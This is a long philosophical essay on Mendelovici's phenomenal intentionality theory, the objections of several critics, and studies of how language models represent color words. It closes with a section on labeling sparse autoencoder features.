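Stratman's worry about defining intentionality by introspected examples is more serious here, because he thinks the definition seems to guarantee that character and content are identical. Whatever people notice by introspection about an experience of a tomato is likely to be part of its phenomenal character. If the definition does guarantee the identity, nobody can discover by introspection that character and content match.

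The definition doesn't strictly guarantee the identity, because pointing to examples doesn't settle what they are examples of. People who define water by pointing to lakes can still discover that it is H2O, and Dretske could accept Mendelovici's examples and claim that they all turn out to be cases of tracking. The objection is more successful against using introspection as a test, because the theory could hardly fail that test, as the dispute over Neander's principles showed.

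Psychological role provides a test that the theory could fail. If people who saw red went on to draw conclusions about wavelengths, their behavior would suggest a content that the reddish character doesn't include. People don't draw such conclusions, so the theory passes, although any theory that assigned primitive red as the content would pass too.

Stratman also points out that identity is symmetrical. If character and content are the same thing, it seems arbitrary to say that character explains content and not the reverse, and Tye and Dretske also identify the character of an experience with its content. Mendelovici answers that the two camps make different further claims about this one thing, which on her view is mostly as philosophers have traditionally taken consciousness to be. Both sides therefore accept that the reddish look is a content, and the mismatch argument is supposed to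 show only that this content is not a tracked property.

### White walls, an imagined apple and grief

The theory would also fail if an experience had a character that was not part of its content. Woodward's white office walls would be such a case if, as he thinks, his experience includes shades of gray but represents only uniform white. Mendelovici could say that the experience represents both a white wall and the uneven light falling on it. This seems a natural description, because people notice shadows on walls.

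Woodward's comparison of seeing an apple with imagining one is harder to answer. He holds that both experiences represent red, but that when he sees the apple, an instance of redness is also present in his experience, which is why the apple seems to be in front of him. If character is just content, Mendelovici has to find the difference in what the two experiences represent. Perhaps the imagined apple is less detailed, or the person doesn't represent it as present. Neither obviously explains the difference, though Woodward admits that his own view needs two kinds of conscious quality and hers needs only one.

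Moods are a more extreme case. The book is officially neutral on whether every phenomenal character is a content, but Woodward thinks Mendelovici is sympathetic to the view that it is. She has argued elsewhere that moods represent affective qualities that nothing has. Woodward can tolerate the claim that redness is only ever represented, but he finds it much harder to accept that the character of grief is just the false representation of a quality that nobody has ever had.

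A tomato can look red without being red, because the look and the tomato are separate, but a grieving person doesn't seem to be describing something separate from the feeling that might lack its quality. The aspect view weakens this objection, because it treats the feel of grief as a real aspect of the person's state. However, on that view the reddish quality is also an aspect of a real state, so Mendelovici has to explain in what sense nothing has it. Her answer depends on her account of truth.

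### A thought that seems too thin for its content

Abstract thought poses the opposite problem, because its content seems to go beyond its phenomenal character. *Immediate and Reflective Senses* (Mendelovici 2019) uses two arguments from David Bourget to show how little of a large number is present to the mind. The first is that the numeral 8,346,182 could have stood for some other number, for all a person is immediately aware of. The second is that it is easy to check that 68 plus 57 is 125, but harder to check the same sum in binary, where it becomes 1000100 plus 111001 is 1111101. If the numbers themselves were before the mind, the notation should not affect how obvious the sum is.

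The psychological role of the thought suggests a much richer content than introspection does, whereas the two agreed about the tomato. Someone who thinks that 68 plus 57 is 125 can conclude that 125 minus 57 is 68, and that a box of 68 eggs and a box of 57 eggs hold 125 eggs in total.

The thought that the mental supervenes on the physical raises the same problem. Its content is, roughly, that no two possible situations could differ mentally without differing physically. But philosophers who have the thought in passing don't usually consider possible situations. They may be aware only of the word "supervenes," an image of one thing above another, or a vague idea of dependence.

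Mendelovici answers by distinguishing two contents. The immediate content is what the thinker is aware of while having the thought. In the thought about the sum, that might be only that it concerns something number-like. The second is a richer content, which the thinker is disposed, after enough reflection, to think the immediate content "cashes out" to. Similarly, a philosopher who introduces the short name "Ent" for a long claim about physicalism can use the name without having the whole claim in mind each time. Mendelovici thinks ordinary concepts work in much the same way.

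This would explain how two people can have thoughts that feel the same but mean different things. In one of her examples, Dimitri understands a father as a biological father, while Dimitra understands a father as a person with a male gender identity and a parental role. When they both think that Marius is a father, their thoughts may have the same character and the same immediate content, but differ in what each thinker would say on reflection.

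In the book, Mendelovici counts only the immediate content as intentionality. People represent the richer content in a derived way, by ascribing it to their own thoughts. This lets her maintain that all intentionality comes from phenomenal character, but on her view most people who think that 68 plus 57 is 125 do not, strictly speaking, have a thought with that content.

Some tracking theorists similarly say that only simple representations get their contents by tracking and that complex ones are built out of these. If Mendelovici may explain arithmetic at a second level, they may too. Her advantage is at the first level, where her theory assigns contents that people recognize in their own experience, unlike the reflectance of a tomato.

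### Addition and quaddition

The sum in Pautz's example comes from Saul Kripke, who used it to ask what makes it true that a person means addition by "plus." Kripke defined a function called quus, which gives the same answer as addition if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Every sum they have done fits both functions, but 68 quus 57 is 5. The words and vague sense of size that accompany their thought also fit both functions equally well.

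On Mendelovici's account, the person means addition because they are disposed to cash out the thought in terms of addition. Pautz notes that this may seem only to move the question to the cashing-out thought, which must itself be about addition rather than quus. Mendelovici replies that the cashing-out thought is a conscious experience whose phenomenal character determines its content. The rich content that the original thought is cashed out into must therefore be one that somebody could experience.

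This is a demanding requirement, because she thinks that the contents available in conscious thought are quite limited. Pautz finds no complete list in the book, but he collects these suggestions:

- approximate number
- identity
- truth and justification
- goodness and badness
- causation
- schematic or gist-like notions
- the cashing-out relation itself

He suggests that arithmetic might be possible if she added the notions of number, zero and successor, where the successor of a number is the next one. Two rules then define addition. Any number plus zero is that number, and a plus the successor of b is the successor of a plus b. To add 68 and 57, she would apply the second rule 57 times and then the first, which gives the fifty-seventh successor of 68, or 125. Quus breaks the first rule, since 68 quus 0 is 5, not 68.

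The two rules exclude quus only if they hold for every number. Someone could follow a variant that holds only up to a limit nobody will ever reach. To exclude that variant, the cashing-out experience would need a character that goes with "every number" and not with "every number up to a very high limit." Few people could tell by introspection whether any of their thoughts has such a character. Mendelovici's theory was convincing about red because the reddish quality was plain to anyone who looked, and nothing comparable is plain here.

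She also has to say which further thoughts count. Someone who thinks about a bachelor may go on to think "unmarried man," "lives alone" and "bachelorette," but only the first gives the meaning. She requires that the thinker accept the richer content as what they meant, which excludes the other two.

### Lina on her island

Pautz develops his objections by imagining that Lina, a character Mendelovici uses, has lived alone on an island since birth. She has no language as a child, but as an adult she invents one and eventually writes "68 plus 57 equals 125" in a notebook.

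The child already has beliefs and desires about particular objects and kinds of thing on the island. She might, for instance, want the fruit from one tree and not from another. Pautz doubts that she is disposed to think that one content cashes out to another, and thinks her experiences and dispositions to act are enough to give her these beliefs. Mendelovici suggests that cashing-out thoughts are undemanding enough for children and animals to have, but Pautz asks whether there is any evidence that they do. His question is fair, because the child's behavior is evidence that she wants the fruit but not that she interprets her own thoughts.

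His second objection concerns how thoughts depend on one another. Pautz accepts that a brain could come into existence, have a single experience of color for 20 seconds and then disappear, although Berger would deny this. If the full content of the sum is also a possible phenomenal character, it seems that a brain could have that one thought and no other mental life, without language and without having been able to perceive several things at once. Pautz thinks such a brain would have no concept of number.

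Mendelovici has suggested that a simple content can have a place in an order of similar contents, as a shade of green does among the colors. But the other contents in the order may be merely possible, so this doesn't imply that the brain must be capable of other thoughts. To show that, she would need to argue that some phenomenal characters can occur only in minds with certain abilities, which is not an absurd claim.

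Pautz's third objection is about language. Before people had language, they had a sense of approximate number but could not think about large exact numbers. They might have been able to tell 60 birds from 120, but not 124 from 125. Many researchers have suggested that language made exact thoughts possible, and Pautz goes further, holding that no human being could have advanced mathematical thoughts without it. Mendelovici allows that immediate contents often include words, so language can help a person keep track of a number. But this does not answer Pautz's question of why Lina could not have had the experience with the full arithmetical content without first inventing a language.

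Woodward objects that the theory makes people infallible about their own meanings. If a thought means whatever its thinker would say it means after enough reflection, a sufficiently reflective thinker can't be wrong. But beliefs and concepts seem to have many effects before anyone reflects on them. In a 1970 experiment, listeners heard a sentence with a missing sound. When the sentence was about an axle, they reported hearing "wheel," and when it was about an orange, they reported "peel." Their knowledge of axles and oranges affected what they heard without any conscious inference.

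Woodward makes the same point with an example about his friend Susanna. He smiles and waves when he recognizes her, without recalling everything he knows about her. If he then said that he had recognized his friend Krista, he would be wrong, because his stored information about Susanna guided him.

Woodward proposes that conscious thought wires the brain so that structures outside consciousness come to carry contents people once entertained consciously. He therefore doesn't conclude that content is independent of consciousness. Mendelovici has told him that she doesn't regard this as a competitor to her account, but he thinks the two are compatible only if they describe different kinds of derived representation. His example still seems to count against her claim that dispositions to ascribe a content are enough to give a thought that content.

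### Truth as a match between content and world

Mendelovici holds that a content is true if it matches something in the world, and that an item matches a content when it has all the features in the content's superficial character. An experience of something red and round would be true of an object that was red in the simple way it appears to be, and round. No tomato is red in that way. This explains how nothing can have this primitive red even though the content red is a real aspect of experiences.

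Woodward finds this puzzling. If contents are aspects of mental states, they can match things outside the mind only by sharing features with them. But tomatoes don't have mental features, and a mind that thinks of a red square is not red or square. Mendelovici replies that a content's deep nature is mental but its superficial character is not. When people think that the world is *like that*, "that" refers to the superficial character, so their thought doesn't require the world to be mental.

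Woodward then asks how an aspect of a mental state can have the superficial character of a red square if neither redness nor squareness is literally an aspect of it. He compares the theory with a medieval account on which a mind thinking of a thing takes on its form. Critics of that account asked why a mind thinking about trees did not become a tree.

Her reply resembles the one she finds poorly motivated when Byrne and Hilbert give it. They say a reflectance can look plain red without looking like anything to do with light, and she says an aspect of a mental state can appear as a feature of a tomato without appearing mental. She is more entitled to appeal to the reddish quality, because the aspect she has in mind is the experience's own phenomenal character. But the red seems to be on the tomato, so when she calls it an aspect of the viewer, she too relies on a nature that introspection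 doesn't reveal.

It is fairly clear how a tomato could match an experience of something round. But after reading her discussion, Pautz still could not see how an aspect of Lina's experience might match the fact that 68 plus 57 equals 125.

### Papineau: experience that is not about anything by itself

David Papineau accepts much of this picture of experience but denies that experience is representational in itself. In his 2021 book *The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, he argues that conscious experiences are states of the subject and not relations to anything. Instances of a conscious property are concrete and have causes and effects, but representing something is a relation to an abstract condition, and such a relation can't cause anything. He concludes that conscious properties are not representational properties.

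On Papineau's view, an experience is like ink marks on paper, which could have had the same shapes and meant something else. It comes to represent something because it correlates with conditions in the environment, and its effects on behavior help determine which of those conditions it represents. Papineau is therefore a tracking theorist about representation but not about phenomenal character. If an experience with a reddish character correlates with a type of reflectance, he need not expect the two to be alike, just as we don't expect the word "tomato" to resemble a tomato.

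Mendelovici (2023), in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience*, replies to Papineau that "representation" can mean either having something in mind, as the thought bubbles in comic books depict it, or being in a state that has truth conditions. In her view, he has shown at most that phenomenal character doesn't supply truth conditions. She agrees that experience is like a movie playing in the head, with no essential connection to the world outside, but she thinks the movie is still what the person experiences, and so is content.

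She adds that we care whether the world is as the movie presents it. A brain in a vat might worry that it is a brain in a vat. On Papineau's account, its experiences are mostly true, since states of a computer reliably cause them. Learning this would not comfort the brain, which wants to know whether the world is as it appears. The swamp copy of a person could want to know the same thing, even though it has no history and so none of the correlations that Papineau requires.

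Mendelovici admits that her own view has a serious problem here. If everything a person is aware of belongs to the movie, it is hard to see what could determine which state of the outside world would make the movie true, since any instruction about how to compare them would be "just more movie." She suggests that people may be able to refer directly to their own experiences and the similarities among them, and build truth conditions from these, but she doesn't claim to have shown it. She also suggested earlier that matching is the right standard of truth because people are disposed to endorse it, but the same problem arises there, since their endorsement is another state of the same mind.

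Papineau (2023), in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, says that the contents Mendelovici describes are only the internal items with which people represent things, and remain "representationally dumb." He shares her intuition that the envatted brain is mistaken, but he can't make sense of the idea that its world fails to conform to its experience. Conformity can't be resemblance, since things outside the mind don't resemble elements of experience. If an experience refers to whatever typically produces it, then roundness becomes a power to cause certain experiences, which is an odd account of shape. The computer that feeds the brain its experiences also has the power to produce them, so they would be true after all. Papineau concludes that naturalist representation is the only kind, and says that its defenders have other ways to explain the brain's mistake.

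Papineau's criticism of conformity seems right as far as it goes, and Mendelovici had conceded much of it. But she doesn't need a theory of truth to claim that people have something in mind when they see red. Papineau is willing to let her call this "intentionality," since he thinks it involves no claim about anything beyond the mind. Yet the red seems to be on the tomato, whereas the marks on a page seem to be only on the page.

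They also disagree about introspection. Papineau holds that people learn about their experiences by noticing which beliefs the experiences incline them to form, so they describe their experiences by the external conditions that would make those beliefs true. If this were right, introspection could not reveal a mismatch, because people would always report the tracked property. Mendelovici objects that if one person had reddish experiences wherever another in the same environment had greenish ones, then on this view neither would have grounds for thinking their own experiences were reddish rather than greenish. It is hard to believe that someone looking at a tomato has no such grounds.

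### What follows from the failure of tracking

Mendelovici argues that her theory succeeds where tracking theories fail. Even if this is true of red, it doesn't show that content comes from phenomenal character, because several philosophers reject the tracking account of color experience and offer other accounts. Berger appeals to what a creature can tell apart, Pautz takes the representation of color to be basic, and Papineau denies that the reddish quality is represented. Only Papineau avoids assigning that quality as a content by setting aside the evidence of introspection. The match with red therefore favors Mendelovici over Tye and Dretske, but it hardly helps her against Pautz, who assigns much the same contents.

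One mismatch is enough to refute the claim that all original content comes from tracking, but it shows only that some original content has another source. This is compatible with a mixed theory on which the reddish content comes from phenomenal character, HORSE gets its content by tracking, and arithmetical thoughts get theirs from the inferences people draw. To defend the view that all intentionality is phenomenal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says relatively few philosophers hold, Mendelovici also has to explain the child's desire for a particular fruit and the difference between plus and quus.

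Stratman says her deeper reason for the theory doesn't depend on mismatches. She thinks that phenomenal consciousness is the right kind of thing to produce aboutness and that causal relations are not. This is most plausible for an experience of red, since just having the experience seems to present a person with a color. It is much less plausible for the experience of thinking that 68 plus 57 is 125, which seems to present only some words and a rough idea of size. The rest of the thought's content seems to depend on what the thinker could go on to say.

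## Color words in language models trained on text

Many language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, have been trained only on text, yet they can say a great deal about red. They are a new kind of case for tracking theories because any connection they have to red things, such as tomatoes, depends on what people have written.

During training, the model receives a passage and predicts the next word or a missing one. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the correct word becomes more probable. "Crimson" and "scarlet" appear near many of the same words, so training affects them in similar ways. Inside the model, each word becomes a long list of numbers, which a series of layers revises in turn. The list at a given layer is the model's state for that word. Researchers compare two states by treating the lists as arrows and taking the cosine of the angle between them,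 which is 1 when the arrows point the same way. If the lists for red, orange and blue were (3, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3), the cosine would be 0.99 for red and orange and 0.6 for red and blue. Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

### Comparing word states with a map of colors

To compare these similarities with those among colors, researchers need a map of colors as people see them. They usually use CIELAB, which gives each color three coordinates: lightness, position between green and red, and position between blue and yellow. Distances in CIELAB approximate how different two colors look, and a distance of about 2.3 is just noticeable. CIELAB maps appearances rather than surfaces, so metamers, such as a ripe tomato and a matching plastic copy, have the same coordinates under the chosen light.

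Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) reported an early study of this kind in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* They took the 18 most common color words from data in which 51 people had named 330 color chips. They put each word into 366 simple sentences about objects such as fans and skirts, averaged the model's states for each word, and used the averages to calculate a similarity for each of the 153 pairs of words. They then compared the ranking of the pairs by similarity in the model with their ranking by closeness in CIELAB. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were the same, and 0 that they were unrelated.

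In the best layers of two text-only models, BERT and ELECTRA, the correlations with CIELAB were 0.24 and 0.23. A correlation of 0.24 means that if you pick two pairs of colors at random, the same pair will be more alike in both the model and CIELAB about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Shuffling which color went with which word made the correlations indistinguishable from zero, so the resemblance is real, though modest.

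Much of this structure can be recovered without a large model. Simple counts of which words occur near each color word scored between 0.11 and 0.17, and fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, scored 0.23. Abdou and colleagues also found that color words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death," fit CIELAB less well, while those that modify many different nouns fit it better. One would expect this if the structure came from people using color words to describe things.

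### Similarity ratings from GPT-4

Researchers can also ask a model to rate how similar two colors are, as psychologists ask people to do. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, used 14 colors with wavelengths from 434 to 674 nanometers. They gave the model each color's hex code, which tells a screen how much red, green and blue light to emit. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89, and a map built from its ratings recovered the color wheel, although wavelengths form a line. But each prompt included three human ratings as examples, and the human data came from a classic study that may have been in GPT-4's training data.

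Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, used a harder test to compare GPT-4's ratings of 93 colors with those of 426 people with typical color vision. Besides calculating a correlation, they removed the labels from both sets of colors and had an algorithm pair them up using only the distances within each set. This is like matching the cities on two unlabeled maps of the same country by the distances between them.

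| Compared with people with typical color vision | Rank correlation | Colors matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 of 93 |
| CIELAB distances | 0.71 | 4 of 93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 of 93 |
| Distances between hex codes | 0.60 | 5 of 93 |
| People with red-green color blindness | 0.57 | 7 of 93 |
| Random matching | about 0 | 1 of 93 |

Distances between the numbers in the hex codes match human judgments badly, so GPT-4 did not simply compare those numbers. But the result does not show what a model can learn from text alone, because GPT-4's training may have included images. It also covers only GPT-4's ratings, since Kawakita and colleagues had no access to the model's internal states.

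### Circles of hue inside models

Researchers can examine the states themselves in other models. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) ran color names through an OpenAI program that turns text into a list of 3,072 numbers. They removed pale colors, very bright ones and some outliers, then reduced the lists to three dimensions. The names formed a loop from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. The loop closes through purple, which has no wavelength of its own. They found it only "weakly plausible" that distances along the loop were proportional to differences in hue, so the order of the colors is better supported than their spacing.

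A loop like this can arise from word statistics alone. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) shows how this works for the months, which also form a circle inside language models. How often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year. If we number the months from 0 to 11 and tabulate these frequencies, each row of the table is the row above it shifted by one place. When neighboring months appear together most often, the strongest patterns in the table, apart from the overall average, are a cosine wave and a sine wave that each complete one cycle in a year. Month k has the values cos(30k°) and sin(30k°) on these waves, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle.

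The months still formed a circle when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that named two months. They explain this by supposing that one hidden variable affects the statistics of many words. For months it could be the season, which also affects how often people write "snow" or "harvest." They did not study colors, but hue could play the same role if the use of words such as "sunset" and "plum" varies with position on the color wheel.

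Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, gave hex codes for colors to four text-only models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and compared the models' internal states across layers with human similarity data. In one Llama model, the states formed a clear circle in the early-middle layers, and the circle was weaker in earlier and later layers. Singh and Chopra caution that this resemblance to the human data is not evidence of human-like perception.

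In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) used people's descriptions of colors, such as "dull teal," instead of codes. They scored agreement with CIELAB on a scale from 0 to 1, where shuffled colors score close to 0. For samples of 122 English descriptions, five text-only models peaked at 0.20 to 0.26 and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. Peaks were 0.31 to 0.41 for descriptions containing a basic color word such as "red" and 0.07 to 0.10 for the rest.

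In three of the five models, the resemblance peaked before the first layer. The peak came later in Singh and Chopra's study, probably because they used hex codes. Several layers have to combine the characters of a hex code before a color emerges, whereas a model has a learned state for the word "red" from the start. In both studies, the resemblance faded toward the last layers, which prepare the prediction of the next word.

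Loyola and colleagues also compared states for the same colors described in different languages. These states agreed with each other much better than with CIELAB, scoring between 0.60 and 0.71 at the start and between 0.29 and 0.56 at the end. The researchers conclude that the models learn a "color-language geometry" and not a "color-perception geometry." They present this as a qualification of *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which proposes that models trained in different ways converge on a shared structure. In their view, the models do converge for color, but on how languages name colors.

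This conclusion seems a little too strong. CIELAB is an imperfect map of human judgments of color similarity, as the results of Kawakita and colleagues show, so even a model whose states matched those judgments exactly would not fit CIELAB perfectly. A weak fit therefore does not settle how well the states match the judgments.

### Models that also receive images

In direct comparisons, models trained on images don't match human color similarities much better than text-only models do, though they should if contact with surfaces mattered most. Abdou and colleagues found no major difference between text-only models and two early models that combined images and text. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on its predecessors about as much for pitch and taste as for color, so they credit its richer training text rather than its images. When Kawakita and colleagues showed GPT-4 color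 patches instead of hex codes, slightly fewer colors matched.

Language also seems to affect how image models organize color. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that such models arrange 100 evenly spaced hues in a distorted circle, with the hues English speakers call green bunched together. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) cites a comparison of sixteen networks with human similarity judgments, in which CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, seemed to come closest.

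Models that receive images also measure color inaccurately. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that five such models agreed with standard models of color naming on 70 to 83 percent of 330 color chips. In *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth*, Yue, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks such as estimating the color temperature of a light. The three best models were off by 715 to 1,056 kelvin on average, while the difference between an incandescent bulb and daylight is about 3,000 kelvin.

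Even a perfect image model would receive only three numbers for each point in a digital picture, so it could confuse metamers just as people do.

### Text, judgments or surfaces

A text-trained model's state for "red" is at the end of a causal chain. A surface reflects light, someone sees it and writes "red," and the model is trained on that text. The state might therefore track a pattern in the text, the color judgments behind the text, or the surfaces people were judging.

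Information-based theories suggest that a text-only model's states for color words represent text rather than colors. A state carries information about something only if the two occur together fairly reliably, and Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that words often occur without the things they stand for. For example, people write about a crimson dragon or a car they might paint red next year. On Dretske's 1981 theory, a state represents what causes it during learning, and for a text-only model that is always text.

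Fodor's test gives the same answer. If people stopped writing "red" when they saw red things, the word would still put the model into its usual state. But if words stopped affecting the model, red things could not affect it at all. The connection with red things therefore depends on the connection with words, and not the other way around. Fodor could reply, as he did about cows, that no single word is essential, because red things also affect the model through "scarlet," the Polish word for red and hex codes. But all of these are text, just as nearly everything that feels warm does so by warming the skin.

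Marjieh and colleagues have evidence that GPT-4's output depends on more than the physical color. They asked it to name the same hex codes in English and in Russian, which has separate basic words for dark and light blue. GPT-4 drew the boundaries between colors differently in the two languages, roughly where speakers of each language do. Since the codes were the same, the difference must come from how people who write in each language divide up the colors.

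For teleosemantics, the answer depends on the states' functions. Models have no evolutionary history, but *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that functions can also arise through learning and design, provided the states reliably help the system succeed. It adds that a state's function depends partly on the parts of the system that use it. In a model that has learned only to predict text, those parts succeed when the model predicts the next word correctly. If everyone had always written that bananas are blue, a model that predicted "blue" would succeed, whatever color bananas were.

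A follower of Millikan could answer that the predictions succeed because writers were describing real bananas. But if Mendelovici is right that color experience is always mistaken, the writers have all made the same mistake about the color of bananas, and the model succeeds by reproducing it.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that some language models have the connection with the world that meaning requires, particularly those further trained on human feedback. In this training, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. If the raters prefer "Ripe tomatoes are red" because ripe tomatoes are red, then the model's state for "red" keeps its role partly because of the color of tomatoes. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for this connection.

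Training on human raters' approval provides the best teleosemantic argument that a language model's internal states are about the world. The argument works well for facts that raters can check, such as the capital of France. When the question is what color tomatoes are, raters prefer the answer that fits how tomatoes look to them. Their approval depends on reflectance only through their color vision, so it selects for agreement with human color judgments at least as directly as for any property of surfaces.

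### Whether a model's word "red" refers to red

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, draw on the externalist view, which goes back to Putnam and Kripke, that a word's reference depends on its history and not on what the speaker knows. Someone who knows almost nothing about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him, because the name has come down through other people's use of it. The text a model receives has this kind of history too, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's own words to refer.

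*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that, according to Kripke, a speaker borrows a word's reference only by intending to use it as others do, so externalism alone does not establish Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects instead that inherited histories explain how a model's words are connected to earlier human uses but do not fully describe reference.

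The objection about intention is serious for anyone who thinks that language models have no intentions. But even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their argument would settle little about the mismatch argument, because it concerns a model's words and not the states that produce them. A parrot's word "red" might inherit its reference from human speakers even if nothing in the parrot represents red. And if the model's word "red" refers to whatever the English word refers to, the dispute about whether red is a type of reflectance applies to the model's word too.

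### What the order of the colors shows

The argument from structural mismatch is harder to apply to models than to people, because Singh and Chopra measured distances between states, not between the things those states represent. Similar states can represent very different things, just as two words that look alike can have very different meanings. GPT-4's similarity ratings are closer to the human evidence, since people and GPT-4 were both asked how alike the colors are.

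If a model places red and violet close together, though their wavelengths are far apart, it has not organized its states by wavelength. None of the studies compared the models with reflectances, but text could hardly convey the order of reflectances, since the word "red" covers surfaces whose reflectances differ greatly. The order of color experience, however, affects what people write. The resemblance between the models' states and color experience therefore counts against the claim that these states represent physical properties by mirroring them. We would also expect this resemblance if the states track patterns in human color language, so a tracking theorist who says they represent those patterns faces no structural mismatch.

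A structural resemblance between a model's states and the colors doesn't show that the model represents color. Williams explains that such resemblances are very common, so they determine a state's content only if the system uses them to succeed at some task. He also warns that a resemblance to one structure can be a by-product of a resemblance to another. A text-trained model's states may resemble the colors only because they resemble the statistics of color words, which themselves resemble the colors. He still thinks text-only models could represent things in the world.

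Loyola and colleagues offer some evidence that the structure matters for tasks. They trained simple classifiers on the states of a model called Mistral, and the best one distinguished warm colors from cool ones with 96.7 percent accuracy. This shows that the states contain the information, but not that Mistral uses it. They also calculated 120 correlations between measures of color structure and accuracy on color tasks, across the layers of several models. Only 15 were statistically significant, and about six would be expected by chance alone.

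The rule proposed for Maxwell and Twin Maxwell required a state both to track color in general and to match the structure of one specific color. GPT-4's ratings come close to such a match, since an algorithm could identify 85 of 93 colors from them, but it is unclear whether anything in the model tracks color at all. The comparison with color blindness also shows that a structural match alone establishes little. People with red-green color blindness see the colors in front of them, unlike a model reading hex codes, but their ratings fit typical human vision far less well than GPT-4's do.

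The evidence from psychological role is different too. Unlike people who simply look at a tomato, GPT-4 explained its ratings in terms of hue, brightness and color spectra, and it can connect "red" with 650 nanometers as readily as with tomatoes. Here its states are less like experiences of red than like the thoughts of someone who has read about it. People blind from birth may be a better comparison, and research that Abdou and colleagues cite shows that they understand color similarity very well. Most of us would say they can think about red. But a blind person can also ask a friend which of two shirts is red, and then wear that one.

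## Features inside models and the labels researchers give them

A text-trained model's state for "red" is a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to anything recognizable. One number may be high for several unrelated topics, and one topic may affect many numbers. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in a model's states that each respond to some regularity in the text, and give them short labels such as "possessive 's." Many of these labels are wrong. A wrong label can look like the mismatch that Mendelovici finds in color experience, but the only mistake may be the labeler's.

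### From a model's state to a label

Researchers usually extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rewrite the model's states as a few active features. Its encoder turns a state into a much longer list with one number, called an activation, for each feature. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results, which should come close to the original state. Training penalizes the remaining difference. It also penalizes the total activation, so most activations end up at zero, and typically fewer than 1 percent of features are active at once. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied an autoencoder that rewrites states of 3,584 numbers, from Google's model Gemma 2, as 16,384 features.

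Suppose a state is (6, 8) and three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Activations of 6 and 8 for the first two features rebuild the state exactly, and so does an activation of 10 for the third alone. Training favors using the third alone because its activation of 10 is lower than the combined 14 of the first two. What counts as one feature therefore depends partly on how researchers train the autoencoder.

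Researchers don't tell the autoencoder which features to find. David Chalmers reports in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that just over half of London's 32 boroughs seem to have their own features. He prefers the neutral word "feature" because not all features clearly correspond to concepts, and some may not represent anything.

To label a feature, researchers run the model on a large collection of text, pick out passages that activate the feature strongly, and ask a language model what the passages have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website, publishes many such labels. Another language model can test a label by using it to predict which new passages will activate the feature. Kim and colleagues point out that no independent record of the correct labels exists, so language models both write the labels and grade them.

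A hypothetical feature activates on 1,000 passages, of which 600 are about temperature, 250 are about spicy food, and 150 are about sporting contests, where a preliminary race is called a heat. If the temperature passages activate it most strongly, the top twenty may all be about temperature, and the language model will label the feature "heat," meaning temperature. This label fits only 60 percent of the passages. A random sample of twenty would include about twelve passages on temperature, five on food, and three on contests, which would probably show that the label is too narrow.

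The label can be too broad as well. If the collection contains 2,400 passages about temperature, three quarters of them leave the feature inactive.

A common kind of test could miss both faults. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passes if the first five activate it more on average. The label "heat" could pass on five sentences about boiling kettles and five about tax law, which would not test how the feature responds to curries or races.

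### How often the labels are right

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, had a language model write passages to fit a feature's label and measured how often the passages activated the feature. Across two layers in each of three models, passages written from Neuronpedia's default labels did so 16 to 38 percent of the time. The researchers then trained a model to write labels, rewarding descriptions that led to strong activations. Passages written from its labels activated the feature 27 to 58 percent of the time.

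Many labeling errors are overgeneralizations. *SAGE* (2025) describes a system that corrects overly broad labels by testing them on new passages. *Follow the Features* (2026) gives an example of a Neuronpedia label that does not clearly fit the passages listed with it.

| Published label | What activates the feature | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Web development or programming instructions | The programming language Dart | He and colleagues |
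| Third-person verbs ending in "-s" | "Hates" in film titles | He and colleagues |
| Negative contractions with "n't" | Only "can't" | *SAGE* |
| Numbers after quotes | Spaces before numbers, and the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's" | *Follow the Features* |

Other labels are very good. In an informal check for *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers turned the labels of some features into exact search patterns. About half of the labels were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The paper explains how a test can miss such errors. Suppose a feature activates on "Tom" only after "Hello," and the data never contains "Tom" anywhere else. The label will leave out "Hello" and still score perfectly on a test that uses the same data.

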